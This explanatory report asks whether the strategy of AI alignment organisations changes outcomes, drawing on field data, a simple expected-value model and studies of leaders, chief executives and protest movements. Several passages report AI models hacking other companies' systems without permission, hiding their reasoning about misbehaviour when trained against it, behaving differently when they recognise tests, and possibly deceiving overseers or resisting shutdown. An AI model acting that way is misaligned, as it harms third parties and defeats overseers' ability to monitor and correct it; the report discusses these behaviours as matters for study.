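# Whether the strategy of AI alignment organisations matters, and how to assess it

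## What are alignment organisations, and what counts as strategy?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people who build and use it intend. Developers train modern AI models on data and feedback rather than writing their behaviour line by line, and training can leave a model with tendencies that its developers neither chose nor predicted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence for policymakers, gives an example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because it had learned the wrong goal.

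That report defines a system as misaligned if it tends to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Mild cases are common, and more serious ones have begun to appear. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* reports that by August 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models hacked into other companies' systems without permission. The larger worry is that future systems could deceive their overseers and resist shutdown while pursuing a goal nobody meant to give them. At the extreme this is an existential risk, which *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, defines as a risk of human extinction or "an equally permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity".

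Experts disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, reviewers of a report on the danger by the researcher Joe Carlsmith gave probabilities of a catastrophe by 2070 that ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%. Some sceptics expect AI to remain a tool under human control, and others regard talk of extinction as a distraction from the harms AI already causes. Most people who run alignment organisations think the risk is substantial, or that even a 1% chance justifies a good deal of work.

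### Who does the work

In this report, an alignment organisation is any body that works to make advanced AI safe. Some are research groups. Redwood Research, for instance, works on AI control, which means keeping a model from doing serious harm even if it is misaligned. Others are funders, which support many of the research groups. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and the growth of the field in 2026.

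Training programmes bring people into the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that BlueDot Impact, which has a small staff, has helped thousands of people learn about AI safety and look for jobs in it. Policy and campaign groups try to influence governments and the public. One of them, ControlAI, signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, alongside a teachers' union and a congress of Christian leaders. Some of this work now involves elections. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes how political action committees that favour AI safety became a major source of money before the US midterms.

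Finally, there are safety teams inside AI companies, such as Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. Their position is unusual because their employers also build the systems they worry about.

These organisations don't share one plan. NDTV Profit describes AI safety as a coalition of camps whose priorities sometimes clash, and they disagree even about which harms to work on.

The field is small, but its exact size is uncertain. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counts about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work, mainly policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's figures for 2022 were 300 and 100. 80,000 Hours considers the 2025 total too low because it covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and estimates that a few thousand people work on major AI risks of all kinds. For comparison, the Nature Conservancy,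 an environmental charity, employs 3,000 to 4,000 people.

Company staff are the hardest to count. For the column *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* (Mint), a Bloomberg columnist asked the data firm Glass.ai to search public profiles. It identified 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3%. The column reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that this was too low, but none offered another figure. Part of Anthropic's objection was that safety work runs through all its main teams, in which case a headcount of safety specialists misses much of it.

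Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, and they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If these grantmakers choose badly, a large part of the field ends up working on the wrong things.

### Strategy, execution and talent

Strategy is the choice of which goals to pursue, how to pursue them and what resources to use. Execution is how well people carry out the chosen work, and research talent is the ability to find good answers to whatever question they have picked. An organisation can be strong in one of these and weak in another.

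A project can be well run and still have a poor plan. Many AI models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they act, and developers can read it for signs of trouble. Suppose a safety team decides to train a model to stop producing alarming reasoning. It hires excellent engineers, meets every deadline and watches the number of alarming passages fall. OpenAI researchers tested this kind of training and found, according to a summary by 80,000 Hours, that it can teach a model to hide its thinking about misbehaviour without stopping the misbehaviour. In that case the team would have made misbehaviour harder to detect, and better engineers would only have done so faster.

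OpenAI's Superalignment team is closer to the reverse. The company announced it in 2023 under two prominent researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and promised 20% of its computing power for safety research. The plan had clear strengths: senior people, serious resources and a place inside a leading company. Within a year OpenAI had dissolved the team and both leaders had left, as Mint recounts. The plan failed in execution, but relying on computing power that someone else could withhold could also be called a strategic error, so the line between strategy and execution is not always clear.

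Strategic competence is the ability to make such choices well given what people can know at the time, and to change them when the evidence changes. Alignment organisations face three kinds of strategic choice.

- **What to fund.** Money and staff time spent on one group are not available for another. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down even good proposals so that it can concentrate on its most important bets.
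- **What to research.** A group might try to read a model's goals from its internal workings (interpretability), find ways for people to supervise systems cleverer than themselves (scalable oversight), or assume the worst and restrict what a model can do (control).
- **What to say.** More than 1,100 researchers at top AI labs have signed a petition for the US government to help slow AI development. Someone with the same worries might instead stay quiet in public, hoping to keep influence inside a company or a ministry.

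Such a choice often depends on a crux, a belief that should change the decision if it proves false. An obvious crux is when very powerful AI will arrive. Training undergraduates makes good sense if that is fifteen years away, but much less if it is two. Coefficient Giving has a team that works only on what to do if very powerful AI is a few years away, while its other teams hedge across different dates.

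### The vocabulary of assessment

An organisation's theory of change is its stated series of steps from its activities to the outcome it wants. For example, a training programme might teach people about AI risk so that some of them take safety jobs, their work makes AI systems safer, and a catastrophe becomes less likely. Writing out the steps shows which are hardest to check. The programme can easily count its graduates, but it is much harder to confirm that their work makes AI systems safer, and nobody can directly observe a fall in the chance of catastrophe.

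Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the organisation or decision. If 100 graduates of a programme take safety jobs and 70 would have done so anyway, the programme's counterfactual contribution is 30 people, before adjusting for replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same thing. If each of the 30 beat another applicant who was nearly as good, the gain to the field from each hire is the difference in quality between the two, plus the value of whatever the losing applicant does instead.

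Hazell says that AI safety funders, including Coefficient Giving, have a strong record of seeding organisations that would not otherwise have existed. This is the right kind of claim to make for a funder. But he has worked as a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, and supporting the claim requires some account of what the founders would have done without the grant.

The same reasoning applies to harm. When a company considers publishing a model for anyone to download, some analysts ask about its "marginal risk", the extra danger beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that each release may add an acceptably small risk while many releases together add a large one. Even if every actor can truthfully say that someone else would have done the same, that is a poor excuse for all of them together.

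A decision can be judged ex ante, on what was known when it was made, or ex post, on how it turned out. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of a very large benefit may be an excellent bet, even though it will look like waste nine times out of ten. A badly reasoned decision can also turn out well. In 2026, the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety grantmaking wrote that people who had long taken the early arrival of powerful AI seriously were looking increasingly correct. This judgement is ex post, and those people may have had good reasons at the time or may just have guessed right. Which of these is true affects how far to trust their next forecast.

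Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems more able, whether or not it makes them safer. A method that lets an AI agent work on a task for a day instead of an hour counts, whatever its inventors intended. Many alignment organisations aim for differential progress, which means advancing safety faster than capabilities. This allows for some capabilities work. If a technique brings reliable oversight forward by a year and powerful AI forward by six months, safety gains six months on capabilities. Safe Superintelligence, the company that Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, says it intends to advance capabilities while keeping safety ahead, as Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. There is no agreed unit for measuring progress in either safety or capabilities, so two informed people can disagree about whether a piece of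 research helps safety more than it speeds up capabilities.

### Why ordinary feedback is missing

A charity that hands out mosquito nets against malaria also has to ask what would have happened without it, but it can find out. It can give nets to some villages before others, count the cases in each and adjust next year's programme. If nets cut the share of children who fall ill from 10% to 9%, a simple trial with 20,000 children in each group would very probably detect the difference.

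Suppose an alignment organisation cuts the risk of an existential catastrophe from 10% to 9%, which would be an extraordinary achievement. There is only one world, so there is no comparison group. If no catastrophe happens, that outcome had a 91% chance with the organisation's help and a 90% chance without it. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that the organisation had made this difference should now think it about 50.3% likely. A catastrophe would be slightly more informative, but there might be no survivors to learn from it.

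Organisations have to make decisions before even that much evidence is available. In the meantime they watch earlier signs, such as published results, new laws and the behaviour of current models. These signs have some value, but how much depends on whether they predict what far more capable systems will do. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds too little evidence to tell reliably whether today's capabilities and tendencies would grow into a loss of control. Tests are also less informative because leading models can sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

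Outcomes are also hard to attribute to one organisation because many people contribute to them. Suppose an AI company adopts a safety technique and its next model behaves better. The credit might belong to the academics who devised the technique, the funder who paid them, the employee who argued for it in meetings or the regulator the company feared. Blame is as hard to divide. Existing safeguards fell short in the hacking incidents of 2026, but we can't tell from those incidents whether a particular safety team failed or prevented something worse.

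There are two separate questions about alignment organisations. The first is whether the quality of their strategy changes the chance that advanced AI turns out safely by enough to matter. The second is whether anyone can tell a good strategist from a bad or lucky one before the outcome is known. Strategy could matter a great deal and still be almost impossible to assess, in which case funders and recruits would be making some of their most important choices with little evidence.

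## By what steps could an organisation's strategy change the outcome?

An alignment organisation can affect how AI turns out only through what other people do. Suppose a funder pays for research on reading a model's goals from its internal workings. Researchers do this work instead of whatever they would otherwise have done. If they succeed, they produce a method that would have come later or not at all. An AI company then has to use the method on the models that matter before it is too late, and the method has to work on them. A campaign group depends instead on voters and ministers to bring about a rule, and on companies to obey it.

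How much an organisation's work affects the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment is and how much outsiders can influence AI developers. Outside research makes little difference if alignment is easy enough for companies to solve with ordinary engineering, or so hard that nobody will solve it in time. If developers ignore outsiders, a good method may be published but never used.

### A simple model

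Nobody knows which of these conditions hold, so it helps to consider several possible worlds at once. For each world, take the probability that it is the real one and multiply it by the amount that better strategy would change the chance of a good outcome there. The gain from better strategy is the sum of these products:

gain = Σ (probability of the world × change in the chance of a good outcome in that world)

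Suppose, for example, that there are three possible worlds. In the "safe anyway" world, companies solve alignment while making products that people will pay for. In the "lost anyway" world, the problem is too hard to solve in the time available, or nobody with the power to stop AI development will listen. In the third world, an organisation's strategy could change the outcome.

| World | Probability | Chance of a good outcome now | Chance with better strategy | Contribution to the gain |
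|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe anyway | 30% | 95% | 95% | 0 |
| Open to influence | 40% | 40% | 50% | 4 points |
| Lost anyway | 30% | 5% | 5% | 0 |

Better strategy across the whole field raises the chance of a good outcome from 46% to 50%. An organisation that steers a tenth of the field's effort accounts for 0.4 of those 4 percentage points. If others would have done half of its work anyway, its contribution falls to 0.2 points, or a one in 500 chance of changing the outcome. If a bad outcome killed everyone alive, that chance would save about 16 million lives on average, which is why people in the field take such small probabilities seriously.

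The strategy could also do harm. Suppose the field wins attention for AI risk by telling governments that AI will decide who runs the world, and some of them respond by racing to build it. In the safe-anyway world, companies that would have had time to test their systems properly now rush the tests, and the chance of a good outcome falls from 95% to 85%. That lowers the overall chance by 3 points (30% of the 10-point drop), so the net gain shrinks from 4 points to 1. The organisation's share, calculated the same way, falls from 0.2 points to 0.05.

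A slightly larger mistake, one that lowered the chance in the safe-anyway world by a little over 13 points instead of 10, would cancel everything gained elsewhere. The essay *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure* argues that in some domains one big mistake can wipe out all of a movement's good efforts, and gives the example of environmentalists who misjudged nuclear power.

### Which inputs drive the answer

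Each contribution is a product, so halving any factor halves it, whether that factor is the probability of the open world, the improvement within it, the organisation's share of the effort, or the part of its work that nobody else would have done. The 40% starting chance in the open world doesn't affect the result, because only the change in that chance counts. So someone can be pessimistic about the overall odds and still think strategy matters a great deal.

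The next table uses the same strategy, which gains 10 points in the open world and loses 10 in the safe-anyway world, and varies only the beliefs about which world is real. These numbers are also invented.

| Belief | Safe anyway | Open to influence | Lost anyway | Net effect of the strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is probably easy | 60% | 10% | 30% | −5 points |
| The example above | 30% | 40% | 30% | +1 point |
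| Outsiders have a lot of influence | 10% | 60% | 30% | +5 points |
| Almost nothing will help | 5% | 10% | 85% | +0.5 points |

Whether a plan is a serious mistake or a great success depends on which beliefs it is judged by, so two organisations can pursue opposite plans without either reasoning badly. Optimists have as much reason to care about strategy as anyone, since they have more to lose from a plan that backfires. Strategy matters least to people who are nearly sure that the world is doomed.

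Well-informed people disagree about these probabilities. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction, assuming no further progress on alignment, from 40–50% to 5–8%. On his figures, even perfect alignment research from now on could lower the risk by at most 8 percentage points. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher who expects current methods to be enough, left his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative work.

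Others think the outcome is much less settled. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how people might avoid an AI takeover, gives a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding one even if the safety field stops growing and finds nothing surprising. It still concludes that things could go many different ways, and that extra effort is most valuable when that is the case. *How hard a problem is alignment?* puts the total work required above that of making steam engines safe but probably below that of the Apollo programme. Its rough guess is that the field has done 10–20% of that work. If so, how the field approaches the other 80–90% could matter a lot, provided there is time to do it.

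### The case that strategy hardly matters

The main argument that strategy doesn't matter is that larger forces decide the outcome. Companies compete for customers and states for military and economic advantage, so any developer that slows down expects a rival to overtake it. The sums invested in AI are also enormous. The second post in Richard Ngo's series *What just happened?* (2026) cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. The capital budgets of five technology companies now exceed the whole world's investment in oil and gas production. Coefficient Giving's planned $1 billion for 2026 is tiny by comparison.

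There was a similar imbalance in staffing. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared the roughly 300 technical alignment researchers at the time with at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. At OpenAI, about seven of roughly 400 people were on the scalable alignment team.

In the model, this argument makes the open world less likely and each organisation easier to replace. Several commenters on Ngo's second post also argued that organisations are replaceable. One wrote that a company can't release a model that it can't align, so it has to pay for alignment itself. Another argued that if everyone worried about AI risk had refused to do anything that might speed AI up, Google, Facebook, Nvidia and the universities would have carried on more slowly. A third estimated that the safety community had brought powerful AI forward by 24 to 48 months at most.

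Whether safety research sped up AI at all is a separate dispute, but even that sceptical upper limit of two to four years is a long time for a field that may have most of its work still to do. Budget comparisons can also mislead, because most AI spending goes on chips, buildings and electricity, and an organisation doesn't have to outspend a company to persuade it to run one more test before a release.

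Commercial pressure doesn't cover every safety problem either. Raemon, a commenter on the same post, distinguishes problems that companies can easily see from problems that are hard even to describe. A chatbot that insults customers will get attention without a charity's help, but companies may overlook a model that behaves well in every test for reasons that will stop applying once it is more capable. An organisation can therefore change how replaceable it is by choosing different problems. The example organisation contributes 0.04 points instead of 0.2 if others would have done nine tenths of its work, and 0.36 if they would have done only one tenth. However, obscure problems are harder to make progress on, and Raemon is willing to grant that most such work will prove useless.

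### Why a few early choices might count

The case that strategy matters rests on how small the field was when people made some of the most important decisions. In 2010 few investors took seriously the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. The opening post of Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026) recounts how Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), introduced the investor Peter Thiel to two founders of DeepMind at an event MIRI co-hosted. Thiel later told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that Yudkowsky's endorsement had meant a lot. But one of Thiel's partners, Luke Nosek, drove the first investment, and nobody knows whether DeepMind would have found the money elsewhere.

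An organisation can easily misjudge its own share of the effort. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in return for a seat on its board. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, so the grant looked like about 3% of the total. According to Ngo, however, only $133 million of donations ever arrived, which made the grant more than 20%. If the model's "share of effort" is wrong by a factor of seven, its answer will be wrong by the same factor.

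The board seat gave access to the small group of people who could overrule the chief executive. A reply to *Stephen Fowler’s Shortform* discussed whether the seat's effect on OpenAI's governance had been "underwhelming". It cited November 2023, when the board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and market prices implied that he might well stay out. If he had, a critic who favoured the firing would probably have judged the seat very differently. But most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. A single event that could have gone either way is weak evidence, but it suggests that a few board members can come close to changing who runs a leading AI company.

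Early choices can also limit what is possible later, which social scientists call path dependence. Anthropic had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company held it back for fear of speeding up the race. A commenter on Ngo's second post calls this one of the most consequential decisions in the history of AI safety, because Anthropic may have given up the public standing that OpenAI gained instead. The race started anyway, as people who think larger forces decide the outcome would expect, but Anthropic's decision may have determined who led it. That could matter if the companies differ in how they treat safety.

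Karen Hao, who wrote a book on OpenAI, goes further. Ngo quotes her as saying that what OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable" and that the race to build ever larger models could have started nowhere else. Ngo thinks this is wrong, because computing power was becoming cheaper and someone would eventually have built large language models. On an intermediate view, the technology was coming anyway, but its date and its owners were not fixed.

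### Did the community underestimate its own power?

Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, believes that people in alignment have repeatedly treated themselves as bystanders when they were not. He calls this "jumping down the slippery slope". Someone decides that an outcome is inevitable, concludes that contributing to it does little harm, and becomes one of its main causes. His central example in the opening post is an email in which Altman proposed what became OpenAI. Altman wrote that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to develop it first.

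Ngo thinks it is a mistake to reason about small additions to a large total when so few people took very powerful AI seriously that each of them was a large part of the total. For example, people at OpenAI could correctly say that another company would soon release something similar to ChatGPT. But DeepMind and Anthropic were building the similar systems, and people who said they were working on alignment played a leading part there too. Each team was replaceable on its own, but if all three had held back, the delay might have been much longer. The model's deduction for replaceability is therefore wrong when the replacements come from the same community and follow the same reasoning.

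Ngo also argues that underestimating one's influence is worse than overestimating it. Suppose a project would do 3 points of harm if the whole field joined in. An organisation that steers half the field but thinks it steers a hundredth will join expecting to do 0.03 points of harm, and will actually do 1.5. An organisation that steers a hundredth but thinks it steers half will turn the project down, which prevents only 0.03 points of harm and forgoes whatever benefit it hoped to gain. For harmful projects, his argument therefore holds as long as the forgone benefit is small. It is weaker when the organisation gives up something valuable to safety, such as a voice inside a leading company.

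*Misjudgment Exacerbates Collective Action Problems* (Lewis, Srna and colleagues, 2024) provides some general evidence that people make the error Ngo describes. Its results suggest that individuals fail to act on shared problems partly because they underestimate how much difference one person makes, in addition to the usual explanation that they care more about themselves than about others. This makes Ngo's diagnosis more plausible, but the finding is about people in general and can't show that AI safety funders and researchers made the same error.

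Ngo's critics reply that the community had too few people and too little leverage to win. If safety-minded employees had to make up half of a company's staff to win an internal dispute, and they made up only 5%, neither doubling their number nor showing more courage would change the outcome. The sensible strategy would be to recruit quietly until they could win. The real proportion is uncertain, because Glass.ai's figure of 3% leaves out employees who care about safety but work on other things.

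A commenter on the opening post offers a simpler explanation of the record. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If no available plan would have produced a better balance between safety and capabilities, it is not clear that anyone made a mistake.

Withholding research can also harm the organisation that does it. Jan Kulveit, of the Prague research group ACS, says in a comment on the second post that in early 2023 its members saw several ways to make language models more capable but chose not to write them up. They got almost no credit for this, and for the next couple of years the group struggled to keep staff and raise money. Another commenter had urged the research collective EleutherAI not to publicise chain-of-thought prompting, which improves a model's answers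 by having it write out its reasoning. He now doubts that the silence made a difference and isn't sure he would do the same again.

Ngo accepts that most people won't make such sacrifices, but he argues that most don't have to, because small groups with high standards can gain influence quickly, as the early writers on AI risk did. He also advises people to choose as if they were deciding for many others like them. That rule can support either leaving AI companies or staying. Another commenter argues against leaving because, if everyone who worries about AI refused to work at these companies, they would be staffed only by people who don't worry.

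Those who think the community had a large influence and those who think it was weak can both be partly right, because it takes much less power to start a race than to stop one. A single introduction, grant or research result can help one willing company move faster, but slowing down requires every leading company to agree, or a government strong enough to make them. The evidence of the community's influence comes mostly from things it helped to start, and the evidence of its weakness mostly from attempts at restraint, such as the firing of Altman. So an organisation that helped to launch a company could not necessarily have stopped one, and an organisation that has failed to stop anything may still be able to do a lot of harm.

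### What short timelines change

If very powerful AI will arrive soon, it is more valuable for an organisation to choose a good strategy at the start, because it has less time to recover from a bad one. An organisation that spends two years on the wrong plan loses about 13% of its available time if such AI is fifteen years away, and about 67% if it is three years away.

But a close deadline can also make the open world less likely, because by then companies have settled on their methods and investors have committed their money. In a comment on Ngo's second post, Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, says he expects employees to lose influence over AI companies quickly as AI does more of the research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a short timeline cuts the probability of the open world from 40% to 20% but doubles the improvement that good strategy makes there, from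 10 points to 20. The expected gain is 4 points in both cases. Whether short timelines raise or lower the value of strategy depends on which of these effects is larger, and nobody has measured either.

Organisations can influence the deadline as well as plan around it. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that the field probably won't finish in time at its present pace. It therefore recommends that the field more than double its growth rate and, if possible, buy more time.

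Acting on a forecast that AGI will arrive soon is risky because the forecast may be wrong. In 2019 Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, argued that AGI might be about six years away. Ngo thinks people with this view were right to expect faster progress than almost anyone else did, but wrong about the date. An organisation that stopped training students in 2019 because of such a forecast would have lost several years of recruits it could have used by 2026. Ngo also thinks fear of short timelines narrows people's thinking so much that they stop asking exactly what they are predicting.

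Sometimes the right strategy, even when chosen early, is to act later. Carl Shulman, a long-standing researcher on AI risk, argues that a pause in AI development would do more good later, when more is at stake, and that pausing too soon could use up the willingness to pause again. Ngo is sceptical of this argument. An organisation that accepts Shulman's argument has to judge when the time for a pause has come, and if timelines are short, it may have only a year or two to get that right.

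## How much does strategy matter in companies, governments and social movements?

Nobody has measured how much an alignment organisation's choices change how AI turns out, but economists and sociologists have tried to measure the effects of leaders, managers and strategies in other fields. This is hard mainly because results also affect who is in charge. Voters tend to keep presidents during booms and may remove them in recessions, so a president can stay in office because of a strong economy they did not create. The best studies therefore look for changes of leader or management that were unrelated to recent results.

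### National leaders

When a president dies of a heart attack, the country changes leader for a reason that is unlikely to be its economy. Jones and Olken (2005) studied such changes in *Do Leaders Matter?*, using data on national leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000. Of the 105 leaders who died in office, they excluded the 28 who were assassinated, because an economic crisis might provoke an assassination. They kept the 57 deaths from illness or accident for which they had enough growth figures. For each death, they compared the country's average growth in the five years before with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed more around these deaths, in either direction, than it normally does in the same country.

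Across the 57 deaths of national leaders that Jones and Olken studied, the average change in economic growth was almost exactly zero, as one would expect if some countries lost a good leader and others lost a bad one. But the variance of the changes was 31% higher than normal, from which Jones and Olken calculate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. After ten years, a country that grows at 3% is about 16% richer than one that grows at 1.5%. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after him.

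The statistical evidence is moderately strong. If leaders made no difference, shifts this large would appear about 6% of the time on one of Jones and Olken's two tests and about 2% of the time on the other. The effect depends on how much power the leader has. It was about 2.1 percentage points of growth among 29 autocrats, and there was no sign of it among 22 democratic leaders. It was clearest in autocracies without political parties, although only nine of the deaths fall into that group.

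Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, studied the same question using every change of leader. They measured how well differences between leaders explain variation in a country's growth, then shuffled the order of each country's leaders and measured again. The true order explained growth better than 997 of 1,000 shuffled orders. They also estimate a good leader's effect at about 1.5 points, and they too find little evidence of an effect in democracies. They point out that leaders may still matter there, because democracies may choose leaders of more similar quality.

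They found the same pattern at lower levels of government. American governors differ in how much revenue they raise and in property crime during their terms, but there are no detectable differences in their states' incomes or employment. Mayors of large cities had no measurable effect on any of the outcomes tested, including crime, even though mayors appoint police chiefs.

Whether leaders matter more in autocracies is disputed. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate each leader's own contribution to economic growth. Very few leaders had a statistically significant effect, and autocrats were no more likely to have one than democrats. They also found that average growth during a leader's time in office, the most natural measure, is largely useless as a guide to what that leader contributed. So there can be good evidence that leaders matter in general but very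 little evidence about which leaders were good.

### Chief executives and luck

Researchers have argued for half a century about how much chief executives matter, even though the effect should be easier to measure in companies, which publish accounts every year. They usually start with the differences in profitability between companies and years, remove what the year, the industry and the company itself can explain, and then calculate how much more of the differences can be explained by who was in charge. They most often find around 15%.

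In 2014 the management researcher Markus Fitza argued that much of the measured chief-executive effect was noise. According to Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, he found an effect of 17.7% using real profits. When he replaced every profit figure with a random number, which no executive can influence, the same method still gave 13.3%. This happened because most executives serve only a few years, and the average of a few random numbers is rarely zero, so each executive looks slightly good or bad by chance. Fitza concluded that only 3.9% to 5% could clearly be told apart from chance.

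Quigley and Graffin repeated the exercise with 3,627 chief executives at 1,399 American firms and got similar figures. They then used a statistical model designed for data in which years belong to executives, executives to firms and firms to industries. With this model, the effect was 0.1% for the random numbers, which should show almost none, and 21.8% for the real profits.

That deals with luck that varies from year to year but not, as Quigley and Graffin acknowledge, with luck that lasts for an executive's whole tenure. A new chief executive may launch a product that a predecessor developed, or spend years dealing with the effects of a predecessor's mistakes. They answer that such luck should cancel out over many executives, because it makes some ordinary ones look exceptional and some exceptional ones look ordinary.

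Luck that is independent of skill cancels out of an average, but it increases the chief-executive effect, which measures how much executives' records differ. If differences in skill move profit margins by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points and lasting luck moves them by 4, executives' records will have a standard deviation of 5 points (because 9 + 16 = 25). Skill will then account for only 9/25, or 36%, of the variance attributed to executives.

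Fitza (2017) argued in a reply, *How much do CEOs really matter?*, that the effect almost disappears under more realistic assumptions about chance, whichever method one uses. Berry and Fowler's shuffling test, which allows for good and bad spells that last for years, supports him. Among nearly 600 large American companies, chief executives had a statistically significant effect on only one of nine outcomes, the amount of cash the company held, and not on return on assets, the measure in dispute. Hambrick and Quigley (2014) had reported a large effect in *Toward more accurate contextualization of the CEO effect on firm performance*, and a later replication confirmed it in a much larger sample, but a larger sample alone does not separate skill from lasting luck.

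Researchers can avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths, as they did for countries. *Good and Bad CEOs* (Jenter, Matveyev and Roth, 2024) covers 152 sudden deaths of chief executives at listed American companies between 1980 and 2012. Over the four days around the news, share prices fell by only about 1% on average, which could be chance. But in a tenth of cases the price fell by at least 13%, and in another tenth it rose by at least 11%. Shareholders evidently thought some of these companies had lost a very valuable chief executive and others would do better under someone new.

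Shareholders can be wrong, so Jenter and colleagues also checked how the companies did over the next three years. The third with the worst share-price reactions failed 8.5 percentage points more often than comparable firms, and the third with the best reactions failed 5.7 points less often. *Do CEOs Matter?* (Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon, 2020) used Danish hospital records and also found that chief executives affect results, since profitability and investment fall when they are in hospital. Stays by other senior executives had no similar effect.

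These findings conflict less with Berry and Fowler's than they seem to. Berry and Fowler studied very large companies, which may all hire competent people. In Jenter and colleagues' sample, the loss after a chief executive's sudden death was concentrated in the smallest third of firms, where share prices fell by 6.7% on average, while in the largest third they rose by 1.6%. Also, a hospital stay lets researchers compare a working chief executive with an absent one, but not measure how much better one person's strategy is than another's.

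### A randomised trial of management

All of these studies measure everything about a leader together, including strategy, execution, charm and pay. An experiment can isolate one part. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) offered free consulting to randomly chosen plants at large Indian textile firms. The treated plants received a diagnosis of their problems and help fixing them, while the comparison plants received only the diagnosis.

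Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, and within three years their owners had opened more plants. According to Innovation Growth Lab's database of business trials, quality defects fell by about a third, inventory fell by about a sixth, and annual profits rose by about $325,000. The consulting would have cost around $250,000 at market rates, so it would have paid for itself in the first year. Firms that received only the diagnosis mostly didn't take up the harder practices, such as daily quality meetings.

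It is odd that the owners had not already done something so profitable. *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by the research network J-PAL, offers what it calls a speculative explanation. Owners knew about simple practices such as recording defects but didn't believe they would be profitable, and had often never heard of the more advanced ones. Competition had also not driven the badly managed firms out of business.

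Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, returned to the plants nine years after the experiment. The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices, often because a manager had left or the directors had no time, but they were still well ahead of the comparison plants. Firms had copied the practices to their other plants, but few practices had spread between firms.

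The experiment's main weakness is that it was small, covering 28 plants in 17 firms, all weaving cotton. In the long run, the treated firms ran more looms with fewer workers, but neither change was statistically significant. The consultants taught firms to weave the same cloth with less waste, and nobody asked whether the firms should be making cloth. The experiment is very good evidence that execution matters and that poor execution can persist for years, but only indirect evidence about the choice of goals.

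### Strategic capacity in protest movements

Alignment organisations are more like protest movements than textile mills, because they want to change what much richer and more powerful bodies do and can't simply buy the result. The best-known argument that strategy decides such contests comes from Marshall Ganz, who spent 16 years with the United Farm Workers before becoming a scholar of organising. In *Why David Sometimes Wins* (2009), he compares two attempts to unionise farmworkers in California.

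The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, set up the Agricultural Workers Organizing Committee in 1959 and gave it money and experienced organisers. Cesar Chavez and a few colleagues started the rival Farm Workers Association in 1962 with hardly any money beyond members' dues. In September 1965 Filipino members of the AFL-CIO's committee went on strike in the vineyards around Delano, and Chavez's group joined them about a week later. Strikers usually picketed the fields, but growers could bring in other workers. Chavez's group also marched to the state capital and asked shoppers in distant cities to boycott the growers' products. In 1966 Schenley, a liquor company with vineyards near Delano, agreed to recognise the union. The two organisations merged that year under Chavez.

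The boycott shows what Ganz means by resourcefulness. Both organisations faced the same federal labour law, which excluded farmworkers and so gave them no legal right to a union election. But the exclusion also meant that the law's restrictions on boycotts didn't apply to them, and the organisers used this.

Ganz's explanation is that Chavez's group had more *strategic capacity*, by which he means the conditions that make a group likely to keep coming up with good strategies. Three features matter most:

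- **Varied leadership.** Its leaders included farmworkers' children, community organisers and clergy, with ties both to the workers and to sympathetic outsiders. They knew more, and knew more ways of doing things, than a team of career union officials.
- **Regular deliberation.** They met often, argued openly and had the authority to act on what they decided.
- **Accountability to members.** They depended on farmworkers for dues and support, so they found out quickly when a plan wasn't working. The AFL-CIO's organisers answered to the federation's headquarters.

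Resources are what a group has to work with, such as money, staff and access. Strategic capacity is how likely the group is to find a good use for them. The two can even conflict, because a group with secure outside income can continue with a failing plan for longer. Strategic capacity makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and in principle an observer can look for it before anyone knows who will win.

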